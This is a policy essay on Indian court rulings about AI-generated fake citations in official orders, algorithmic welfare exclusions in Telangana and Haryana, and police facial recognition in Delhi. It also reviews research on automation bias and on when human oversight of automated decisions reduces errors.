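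Five days earlier, the Supreme Court had taken a more permissive view of AI in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), saying that its ruling did not affect the "rightful use of AI". In that case, a company law tribunal had relied on six authorities. Three did not exist, and the other three did not contain the paragraphs that the tribunal attributed to them. The appellate tribunal missed this. But the Court held that a judgment that relies on fake material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material had only an indirect bearing on the result. It also called for "a human in the loop at every stage" of adjudication, without defining what that person must do.

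Two months later the Court took the same approach to a customs officer. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, Justice Datta (2026) considered a penalty of about Rs 425 crore for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. The Gujarat High Court had dismissed the importer's appeal, but the Supreme Court checked the officer's citations itself and found that some cases did not exist and others did not support the point. "Assistance can never be substituted for adjudication," it held, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court and AI*. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026) reports that the Court sent the case back to a different officer of the same rank and left any disciplinary action to the officers' appointing authority.

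The rule against invented precedents is easier to enforce than the requirement of application of mind, because a judge can find a breach from one fake citation without working out how much the official thought. But the rule covers much less, because it tests only the citations. An officer could verify every citation in a draft and still adopt the machine's conclusion about the facts without thinking about it.

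The Gujarat High Court came closest to imposing a continuing duty. *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments* (Kanoi, 2026) recounts how a state tax officer cancelled the GST registration of a business, Faiz Enterprise, in an order that cited one non-existent case and two irrelevant ones. An appeal within the department did not correct the errors. The officer, a probationer, apologised to the court and blamed inexperience. According to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026), the state tax office issued instructions on 18 August that require officers to check every AI-supplied authority against official sources, and to ensure human oversight and independent application of mind. Two days later the court quashed the orders and directed that any breach of the instructions would be contempt of court.

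This gives a written requirement of human oversight legal force, but only for tax officers in one state. The detailed parts concern legal sources, so an officer would know exactly how to comply with the duty to check a citation but would have to guess what "human oversight" adds.

*Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the company Quanta Logistics accused a customs commissioner of using AI without independent thought. The department agreed that the court could quash the order, so the judges did not have to decide whether the accusation was true. The case therefore set less precedent than its headlines might suggest.

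The next ruling may come from Telangana, where the widow lost her rice. *Telangana High Court Summons Jangaon Collector For Passing Revenue Order* (James, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the High Court had summoned the collector of Jangaon, who heads the district's administration. The court had repeatedly noticed that the collector's orders appeared to be written by AI. It has not yet ruled on whether AI wrote them or whether that would make them invalid.

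### Who the doctrine leaves out

All these AI cases concern the text of an order or notice, whereas software more often affects a welfare claimant through a score, a flag or a match between two databases. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026), by Kerry Thornhill, explains why this matters. Quanta could search public databases for the cited judgments and find that they were missing. An importer penalised because of a risk score has nothing to look up and would have to ask the department how it had produced the score. The department might not have kept the data.

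For the most part, the doctrine also binds only public authorities. High Courts can sometimes review private bodies that perform public duties, but a private bank's refusal of a loan is normally a matter of contract and banking regulation. A government-owned bank counts as part of the state, so two applicants with the same score and the same file, which nobody read in either case, could have different rights depending on which bank they chose.

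The remedy comes late even against a public authority. The firm in *Chhugamal Rajpal* received its notice in June 1966 and won in January 1971. The Orissa assessments were made in December 2010, and the High Court gave its judgment in March 2023. The taxpayer in the Orissa case had four senior advocates. The widow in Hyderabad could apply for free legal aid, to which Indian women are entitled, but she would first have to learn that an official had accepted the computer's match without checking it. If she won on this ground alone, the court would most likely send her case back to the same department for a fresh decision.

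## Which decisions need a person, and when

A High Court can send a decision back years after an official signed it. A statute could instead require a person to check the decision when it is made, but it would have to define which decisions the duty covers. A government office may use software to correct spelling, sort letters, book appointments and cancel pensions. A law that required a careful human check of all of these would use up the staff needed to check pension cancellations.

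Human oversight should most obviously apply to consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's rights, livelihood, liberty, health or access to services. LiveLaw's *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* proposes a similar test, a right to human decision-making wherever automated systems materially affect "life, liberty, livelihood or dignity". This would cover a decision about someone's pension but not a spelling correction. It doesn't settle what kind of check each decision needs, or whether the check must happen before the decision takes effect.

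### Five questions about effects

Severity is how much a wrong output would hurt the person it affects, given their circumstances. A pension of 750 rupees a month may be most of a villager's income, though it would be trivial to a bank manager.

A decision is reversible if a later correction would put the person back where they were. A tax office can refund an overcharge with interest, but back payment of a pension does not make up for months of missed meals. The Pulitzer Center's *Companies Gain, Elders Lose* reports that in Rajasthan, where officials struck pensioners off as dead or absent, some died waiting for a correction.

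The number of people affected matters because software repeats its mistakes. But the law should not set a minimum number, or a system that wrongly jails one person a year would be exempt from the oversight duty.

A person can contest a decision only if they would learn of it, understand it and have somewhere to complain. India's national auditor, the CAG (2023), examined pensions and family benefits that reached an average of 46.5 million people a year, and reported that grievance mechanisms were missing in states. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works. In 2025, a minister said that the central government had received no specific complaints of wrongful cancellation, although states had cancelled 24.9 million ration cards since 2020 (Outlook India, *Over 2.49 Crore Ration Cards Cancelled Since 2020, Says Centre*, 2025).

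The last question is how far the AI output determines the outcome, which depends on how staff use it in practice, regardless of the written procedure. A flag that an official reads alongside ten other documents has less influence than one that is enough on its own to close the case.

Adding these factors up into a score would be a mistake. Severe, irreversible harm calls for a human check beforehand, even if it affects few people and they can appeal. A more moderate harm can justify the same check if it affects many people and complaint channels are poor.

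### How Samagra Vedika matched a rickshaw puller to a car

According to *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025), Telangana began building Samagra Vedika in 2016 and later extended it to welfare. The system links departments' records on each resident, including pensions, land, electricity connections, ration cards and vehicles. Departments spell names differently, so matching only identical names would miss many records that belong to the same person.

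The state therefore uses entity resolution, a technique for working out which records refer to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes three steps. The software first cleans the records and groups similar ones, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. It then compares pairs of records and scores how likely they are to refer to the same person. In Samagra Vedika, this comparison appears to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. Finally, the software combines the matching records into one profile.

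Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which two records count as a match. If it is too low, the system wrongly lists people as owning other people's cars, and if it is too high, the system misses real owners. Amnesty points out that a state hoping to save money has a reason to prefer false matches. One common way to set the threshold is to assign a financial cost to each type of error and minimise the total. A developer who counts only public money will count a wrongly cancelled ration card as a saving. Amnesty could not find out what threshold Telangana uses. The software belongs to a private company, Posidex, and Amnesty tried to audit the company's general matching product but could not because access was too expensive.

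The rickshaw puller in Hyderabad was Syed Ali, and the car belonged to someone else, Syed Hyder Ali, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), which drew on Al Jazeera's investigation. The state deleted the family's ration card in 2016, while Syed Ali was still alive. His widow, Bismillah Bee, applied for a new one and waited more than four years for an answer. In 2021 the state refused her application because of the car. The Reporters' Collective, whose journalists worked on the investigation, reported that even after officials accepted that the car was not his, they found another reason to refuse her.

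Officials in several states told the same reporters that they simply rejected anyone the algorithm classified as rich, because "people lie and hide their wealth". An official who believes this will assume that an applicant who denies being rich is lying. More time per file would not help much, since the official has already decided to trust the algorithm over the applicant.

The number of families who lost cards through such matches is uncertain. S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, brought a case over the cancellation of 1.9 million cards in Telangana. His petition said that nobody had informed the families, who found out when the ration shop turned them away (The Caravan). His lawyer told the Supreme Court of India that a computer algorithm had driven the cancellations (The News Minute). On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, the court ordered the state to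 verify in the field every card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. It also told the state's chief secretary to disclose what field checks, if any, the state had made before the cancellations. The order does not mention Samagra Vedika, and it would be wrong to attribute all 1.9 million cancellations to the system.

The Reporters' Collective, which had data on the re-verification up to July 2022, puts the number of people wrongly denied food at over 15,000. That would be under 1% of the cancelled cards, counting one card per person. Masood says the chief secretary told the Court that a million people had reapplied after losing their cards. This does not show a million mistakes, because ineligible people can reapply too. The Collective's figure, however, can include only the mistakes that somebody had found.

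Bee and at least four other women petitioned the Telangana High Court. In November 2023 the court held that two of the petitioners were eligible, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards.

Jayesh Ranjan, then the state's top IT official, told South First that the system filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, that staff personally verified cases where it had missed a genuine beneficiary, and that the journalists had found only one wrongful exclusion. The 95% figure covers only ineligible applicants, so it doesn't show how many eligible people the software wrongly excludes.

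The answers to all five questions show that a person needs to check a ration card cancellation before it takes effect. The family loses food, cannot recover the missed meals and may not hear of the decision until the shop refuses them. The same rule applies across the whole state, and officials treat its output as final.

### One per cent of ten million

Telangana has about 10.5 million ration cards, according to the Deccan Chronicle. A system that screened ten million households and wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 100,000 households in error. At the state's average of just over three people per card, more than 300,000 people would lose subsidised food.

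Now suppose that it also flags 400,000 households that are ineligible, and misses none. The system has judged 99% of households correctly, but one in five of the 500,000 flagged files is a mistake. An official who has heard only that the software is 99% accurate will expect one mistake in a hundred files, and will probably read them accordingly.

Human clerks can easily have an error rate above 1%, but their mistakes tend to differ from one office to the next. A bad matching rule produces the same error for everybody with a common name, though an engineer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once.

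### Haryana's living dead

Haryana gives each family an eight-digit number, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, linked to official records of births, deaths, property, tax and electricity use. In 2022 the state stopped Dhuli Chand's pension because the database listed him as dead. His family visited the district offices at least ten times, five of them with him. At 102, he led a mock wedding procession through Rohtak to show that he was alive (Pulitzer Center, *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead*, 2024). He got his pension back after the procession and a meeting with a local politician.

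Some checks take very little time. An official could have settled Chand's case by looking at him. Daya Kor, a widow, lost her pension because the database listed incomes of 600,000 rupees each for her and her nine-year-old granddaughter. Even an officer with 48 seconds for the file should notice the child's income.

In August 2023 the chief minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, told the state assembly that Haryana had halted 63,353 old-age pensions and restored 44,050 of them, or seven in ten, after verification. He attributed the halts to data that families had declared themselves. The system had also found pensions that should have stopped. Of the 19,303 that were not restored, 17,661 belonged to people whom the national death register showed to be dead, according to Khattar's website (2023).

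In an earlier written answer, the Haryana Legislative Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), the government reported that 104,655 pensions of all kinds had been stopped and 67,614 restored up to February 2023. The district of Yamunanagar had 35,535 stopped and 32,741 restored in 2022–23, while the next highest district had 2,144 stopped. The government did not explain the difference, but anyone watching the district totals would have had good reason to halt the process.

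The same happened with ration cards on a larger scale. In another answer with the same title, published by the Haryana Legislative Assembly (2023), the government said it had discontinued the cards of 960,235 families in December 2022 and reissued 130,068. This correction rate of 14% is hard to compare with the 65% for pensions, because families had to ask for re-verification of their ration cards, while a state agency was re-verifying the stopped pensions itself. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ration decisions were better.

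Where Haryana used local committees to estimate incomes, a government employee, a computer operator, a volunteer, a social worker and a student each made a separate estimate. The final figure then came from what the government called "logic-based artificial intelligence", so none of the five made the decision.

The state did not tell the reporters whether bad data entry or the algorithm caused living pensioners to be marked as dead. A pensioner's protection should not depend on which it was, or on the Guidelines' definition of AI, since a department could argue that looking up a name in a death register involves no inference and so is not AI. A duty of oversight should therefore cover any automated matching that leads to a consequential decision.

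### The 80% match in Delhi

Facial recognition software scores how similar two faces are. Delhi Police treat a score above 80% as a positive match, according to replies that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained under the right-to-information law. The police say they carry out an "empirical investigation" of such a match before starting legal action, the Deccan Herald reported. They label a match with a lower score a "false positive" but may still pursue the match with corroborating evidence.

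Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* explains that the 80% figure is a similarity score, which one Indian newspaper mistook for an accuracy rate. A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. That chance depends partly on how many faces the police search. If one stranger in 10,000 scores above the threshold, a search of a million photographs will match about 100 innocent people.

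A wrongful arrest is a severe harm, and later correction cannot undo the time spent in custody. The suspect may never learn that a facial recognition match started the case. Whether the match decides the outcome depends on the investigation. It is only a lead if the police go on to find a witness or a phone record, but if an officer just compares the two photographs and agrees with the software, the case still rests on a resemblance. A useful rule would forbid arrest without evidence independent of the match.

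In January 2018 the Delhi High Court directed the police to use facial recognition to find missing children, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). The police later used matches to arrest alleged rioters, without having assessed the effect on privacy (Outlook India's *Why Delhi Police's Facial Recognition Mechanism To Nab Accused Raises Concern*). A false match in the search for a child may lead to an awkward visit, but a false match in the search for a rioter may put someone in jail. The police force and the type of software are the same in both cases, so neither can determine which check the law should require.

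### Effects or a list of sectors

A major advantage of a list of sectors is that deployers can tell from it whether the duty applies. Under an effects test, they must judge the effects of their own decisions. Rebelo's interviews about Haryana describe errors that deprived people of their income being handled as routine "administrative" issues. A department that views such errors this way might well classify its database as low-risk in good faith.

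But a list leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of. The Guidelines' emphasis on critical infrastructure would not obviously cover a ration office. A list that names policing would cover facial recognition used on suspects in Delhi but leave out its use in food programmes, which *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) examines. Sector lists also cover too much. "Banking" includes both software that refuses loans and software that predicts how many people will visit a branch.

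The law should require human oversight based on a system's effects on people, and list uses presumed to have those effects. The EU also lists high-risk uses. Entries should describe what the system does to people, such as "stopping a subsistence benefit" or "identifying a suspect by face". Following Rebelo's recommendation to treat family-ID registries as high-risk would put them on the list. A deployer that considers its use harmless would have to show this before starting.

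Neither approach deals well with harm that builds up across many small decisions. If software delays applications from one district by a week, no single delay looks serious, even though applicants from that district consistently wait longer.

### Checking before the benefit stops

The headline of Chowdhury (2022) quotes the judges as telling Telangana, "You cannot cancel before verification." The remark does not appear in the written order, so it is not a precedent. The central government has told Parliament that it also advised states to verify each identified case, including in the field, so that genuine beneficiaries keep their cards (Parliament of India). This is only advice, and the states are legally responsible for reviewing ration lists.

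One reason to require that a person check a flagged case before a benefit is stopped is that the state can bear a mistake far more easily than an eligible family can. Researchers distinguish exclusion errors, which deny eligible people their entitlements, from inclusion errors, which give benefits to people who do not qualify. Exclusion errors often cause severe deprivation (The India Forum, 2026). Until someone has checked the case, nobody knows which kind of error is at stake. Continuing the benefit in the meantime may lose the state some money, but stopping it may leave an eligible family without food.

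Haryana's pension rate was 2,750 rupees a month. If the state had spent one month checking all 63,353 cases before stopping any pensions, it would have paid roughly 53 million rupees to people who turned out not to qualify. By stopping the pensions first, it withheld roughly 121 million rupees from eligible people for each month that the corrections took.

The department can also find the truth more easily. Haryana had recorded Ram Chander, a pensioner, and his wife as dead. He got one database corrected, then discovered that another still listed him as dead. Their pensions resumed after about six months. Daya Kor's son needed an income certificate to correct the family's record, but officials would not issue the certificate without that record.

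An exception procedure that begins after a system wrongly refuses someone is of little use to a hungry household that does not know about it, though governments sometimes offer such procedures as a safeguard. In the 2018 case on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, the government said that nobody would lose a benefit because authentication failed. Yet surveys in Jharkhand and Rajasthan found failures in roughly a tenth to a third of ration transactions, mostly among manual labourers with worn fingerprints, older people and disabled people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which cites these surveys, also notes reports of deaths in households whose cards officials had cancelled while linking them to Aadhaar.

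The rule should allow an exception where waiting for a person would let harm spread, for example if a gang is emptying hundreds of accounts. The system could then impose a short hold that lapses unless a person confirms it in time.

### Bribes, fraud and scarce staff

The officials who would do the checking are not obviously better than the software, and each new check gives them a chance to demand a bribe. In Telangana, Samagra Vedika replaced in-person verification that had a reputation for being opaque and corrupt. Khattar recalled that well-off families in Haryana, some of which included public servants, had once held ration cards meant for the poor, and that a High Court case led to disciplinary action against officials.

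This is a strong objection, but automation has not removed the people who can take a bribe. The researcher Divij Joshi told Rebelo that enrolment agents and service-centre staff now stand between families and their rations, much as the ration-shop operator used to. Khattar himself said the state was taking police action against field operators who had manipulated the procedure for adding family members to the database. A department can make bribery harder by assigning files at random, recording who decided each one and having a second person re-check a sample. Prior checks would still let some officials take money to keep ineligible people on the list, but that is a smaller harm than cutting off eligible families.

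Fraud was a serious problem before the software arrived. Haryana's chief minister, Nayab Singh Saini, told the assembly in February 2026 that when the state moved to bank payments in 2011, about 1.6 million people in 16 districts were drawing social security pensions, but only 1.14 million accounts were opened. Saini took the gap as a sign of fake beneficiaries, though some pensioners who were frail or lived in remote areas may also have failed to open an account.

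In the same speech, Saini said the state had found discrepancies in nearly 130,000 current pensions and was verifying them without stopping payment (Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026)). Opposition parties say pensions have stopped. If Saini is right, the state that had to restore 44,050 pensions now verifies cases before stopping payment.

Staff are scarce, but if the duty covers only adverse decisions, most outputs need no individual check. In the example of ten million households, an officer who reads 40 files a day for 250 days a year can check 10,000. Checking every household would take 1,000 officers a year, while checking only the 500,000 flagged households would take 50. If each flagged case needs a home visit and an officer can make eight a day, it would take 250 officers.

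Haryana already had people for this work. In 2023 it had 19,825 local committees, or one for about every three halted old-age pensions or 48 discontinued ration cards. In 2022–23 it paid about 250 million rupees to government staff and local operators, more than half of what it spent on the whole programme. Telangana sends teams door to door to inspect applicants for new ration cards, as *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes. A state that can do this could presumably also visit families before cancelling their cards.

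Nationally, the food ministry identified 85.1 million supposedly ineligible beneficiaries and sent the list to the states, which had removed 22.1 million when the minister spoke (The Pioneer's *Centre may issue more ration cards after ineligible holders removed*). At 40 files a day each, about 8,500 officers would need a year to check the whole list. The work would have to happen in stages, with people staying on the rolls until their turn came. Eligible families waiting to join would have to wait longer, because the law caps the number of beneficiaries and removals make room for them.

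Another weakness of limiting the duty to adverse decisions is that it leaves out eligible people whom the software overlooks. Haryana also uses its database to find people who qualify for a pension and offer it to them, and 103,828 had received one this way by August 2023. Nobody needs to approve each offer in advance. But a person whom the software never finds has received no adverse decision, so no check would take place. Someone would notice the omission only by looking for such people, for instance by comparing the pension list with a sample of households.

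### Sorting decisions by the check they need

| Arrangement | Where it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves before the output takes effect | The harm is serious and hard to undo, and the output largely settles the outcome | Stopping a pension or ration card; arresting someone after a face match |
| A person samples the results later | The decision favours the person, or a mistake is minor and fully reversible | Starting a pension; charging a small refundable fee |
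| No check of individual outputs | The output affects nobody's rights, money, liberty or safety | Correcting spelling; sorting letters |
| No use of the system | A check could not prevent the harm, or no law permits the use | Identifying everyone at a lawful protest |

Decisions that look clerical can do serious harm. Haryana automatically updated more than 1.1 million mobile numbers in its family database, using the number linked to the Aadhaar of the head of each family. The state sends one-time passwords to the registered number when people want a caste certificate, so a student whose number is wrong could lose a reserved college place. Checking a sample of the updates would be enough if those affected can correct a wrong number quickly, but a deployer has to trace the later effects of an output to know whether that is the case.

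Better oversight is the wrong remedy for the uses in the last row. When police identify everyone at a lawful protest, correct matches do as much harm as false ones, and an officer who removes the false matches only makes the surveillance more precise. Other systems may produce outputs that nobody can test, such as a score for a claimant's honesty with no evidence behind it, so an overseer would have no grounds for accepting or rejecting them. Amnesty holds that states must never deploy a system if they cannot effectively prevent its harm to human rights.

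Legal authority is a separate condition, and an officer cannot supply it by carefully checking every facial recognition match. The home ministry traced the basis for its national facial recognition system to a 2009 Cabinet note, and the Carnegie Endowment objected in 2020 that such a note is a procedural document, not a law.

A deployer should also have to reclassify a system whenever its use changes. A phone call to confirm a match might have been a reasonable check for software used to find missing children. That check was no longer adequate once Delhi Police began using matches to arrest people, even if the code had not changed.

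## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Requiring an official to check each decision to stop a pension protects pensioners only if the official notices the mistakes. Researchers have tested whether people notice such mistakes by giving doctors, recruiters, bankers and law students software advice that was sometimes wrong. In some experiments people caught most of the errors, and in others they would have done better to accept all of the software's advice.

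The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, an officer makes an error of commission by confirming a false match between a widow's husband and a car owner, and an error of omission by never looking for eligible pensioners missing from the list.

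### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who saw unaltered advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole adjusted gap came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

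Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, NEJM Clinician reports, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were on their own.

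Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats such results as warning signals because they come from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses.

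Wrong advice from software can also do harm even when the software improves results overall. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, while seeing an AI system's estimate. The experts became more accurate on the whole, but at a rate of about 7% they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

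### Recruiters and bankers who overrode the wrong things

People also reject good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which professionals followed a fair system and a discriminatory one equally often. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task and played a trust game with money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

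About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" system that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

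Participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The professionals often overrode the system, but partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not cancel out its discrimination. A regulator who counted overrides could have wrongly concluded that oversight was working well.

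The participants were hiring strangers to add up numbers, which is very different from hiring a colleague, and they had no legal duty to prevent discrimination. But they had been clearly told what was wrong with the system, and most overseers don't get a warning that clear.

### Law students reading court files

The most encouraging experiment comes from Los Angeles. When a debt collector sues someone who never responds, the collector can ask for a default judgment, and court staff have to check the papers without hearing the debtor's side. Their position is much like that of a ration officer reading a flagged file. The staff spend about four minutes on a case, though the papers average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases the court had approved and found that 4% had defects serious enough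 to rule out any judgment.

Sixty-six law students then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of them had an AI assistant that assessed each legal requirement, quoted the passage or table it relied on, and highlighted it in the original document. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes accepted one that students working alone would have avoided.

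Those drafting an oversight law also need to know whether the person improves on the software, not only whether the software helps the person. In Los Angeles, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. On the debtor's address, for example, they scored 92% and the assistant alone scored 89%. They were slightly less accurate than the assistant alone on the seventh, whether the sum in the request matched the original complaint. The differences were too small to be statistically significant.

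Other results are less favourable to the human. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites this result as a reason not to assume that human review improves outcomes. A pension office can't predict how its own staff would do from an average over so many different tasks, but it shouldn't take an improvement for granted.

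None of these experiments took place in India, where the closest evidence is about attitudes. Kapania and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, and found that many treated AI as an authority without needing evidence of what it could do. Most survey respondents were willing to accept AI's decisions. If Indian overseers share this attitude, they may defer to software more than the law students did. But the study did not test whether people could spot AI's errors.

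### Whether routine use erodes skill

Overseers may also get worse at the work they are supposed to check. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000, according to Zhou's summary (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

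The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The two groups of patients also differed, but not every difference could explain the drop. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate.

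A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
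|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before they had it. The Norwegian study has a stronger design because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and compared each doctor with their own earlier record. But it included only 13 doctors, some of the inexperienced ones did only a handful of examinations in the last phase, and the results do not rule out a modest decline among the experienced ones.

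Researchers have therefore not yet established that people lose skill from using AI, but it is a risk to watch for. Both studies also involved doctors who had learned the job without AI. A ration officer who joins after the software arrives may never have compared two sets of records by hand, and so may never have developed the skill.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose that a share *e* of a system's outputs is wrong. An overseer catches a share *d* of those errors, but also changes a share *f* of the correct outputs to wrong ones. The errors that survive are *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs, and the new ones that the overseer adds are (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is the sum:

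*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a system processes 1,000 files and gets 5% of them wrong, an overseer who catches 30% of the errors will correct 15 of the 50 wrong files and miss 35. If the same overseer wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct files, that adds 19 errors. The total is then 54, so review has raised the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the overseer removes more than they add, so *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Dividing by *e* shows that *d*, the share of errors the overseer catches, must be greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. In the example, this threshold is 0.02 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 38%. The table applies the same formula to other systems, again with an overseer who spoils 2% of correct outputs.

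| System's error rate | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Share of errors the overseer must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | More than 8% |
| 10% | 100 | More than 18% |
| 5% | 50 | More than 38% |
| 2% | 20 | More than 98% |
| 1% | 10 | Impossible: even perfect detection removes 10 errors and adds about 20 |

An overseer who is a great help with a bad system can get in the way of a good one. As software improves, the overseer has to get better at telling its errors from its correct outputs, while rarer errors probably make it harder to stay alert.

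Whether an overseer reduces the total number of errors depends on the error rate among the files they read. In the earlier example of ten million households, the software was right about 99% of them, but one in five of the files it flagged was a mistake. Officers who read only flagged files therefore need to catch just over 8% of the errors to reduce the total. This is another reason to concentrate checks on adverse decisions.

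The formula also weights all errors equally. If wrongly cancelling a ration card is ten times as harmful as wrongly keeping one, the 38% threshold falls to 3.8%. The overseer who made the error rate worse is well worth employing, because they prevent 15 eligible families from losing their cards while letting 19 ineligible ones keep theirs. In other settings, wrongly overriding the machine can be the more harmful error. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning of cancer may do far more harm than one who follows up a false alarm.

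A person's *d* and *f* can also change. An officer who becomes suspicious of the software will reject more wrong outputs and more right ones. Rejecting outputs at random makes *d* and *f* equal, which increases total errors whenever the system is right more than half the time. An overseer could also lower the overall error rate while raising it for women or Muslims, which the total would not show.

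People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the company that built a system and the employer that uses it may interpret fairness differently. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can calculate *d* or show that automation bias affected a particular decision. It is easier to agree on whether two records belong to the same man, because a home visit can usually settle the question.

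### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
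2. The condition protects the public only if overseers can do what the policies expect, such as noticing bad outputs and overriding them.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this.
4. The algorithms' faults therefore remain largely uncorrected.
5. Meanwhile, the overseer's presence reassures people about systems that they might otherwise reject, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.
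6. Oversight policies therefore legitimise flawed systems without fixing them.

The third premise has attracted the most research, and it is too strong as a general statement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. Green also cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Los Angeles students caught most of their assistant's mistakes.

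The Pakistani physicians, however, were experts at diagnosis, and bad advice still misled them. A real job also brings pressures that an experiment lacks, including pressure to agree with the machine, as Australian welfare staff found under Robodebt. The evidence supports only a weaker version of the third premise, that people often fail at oversight and that nobody can assume a particular group will succeed until it has been tested. This version is enough to support most of Green's conclusions.

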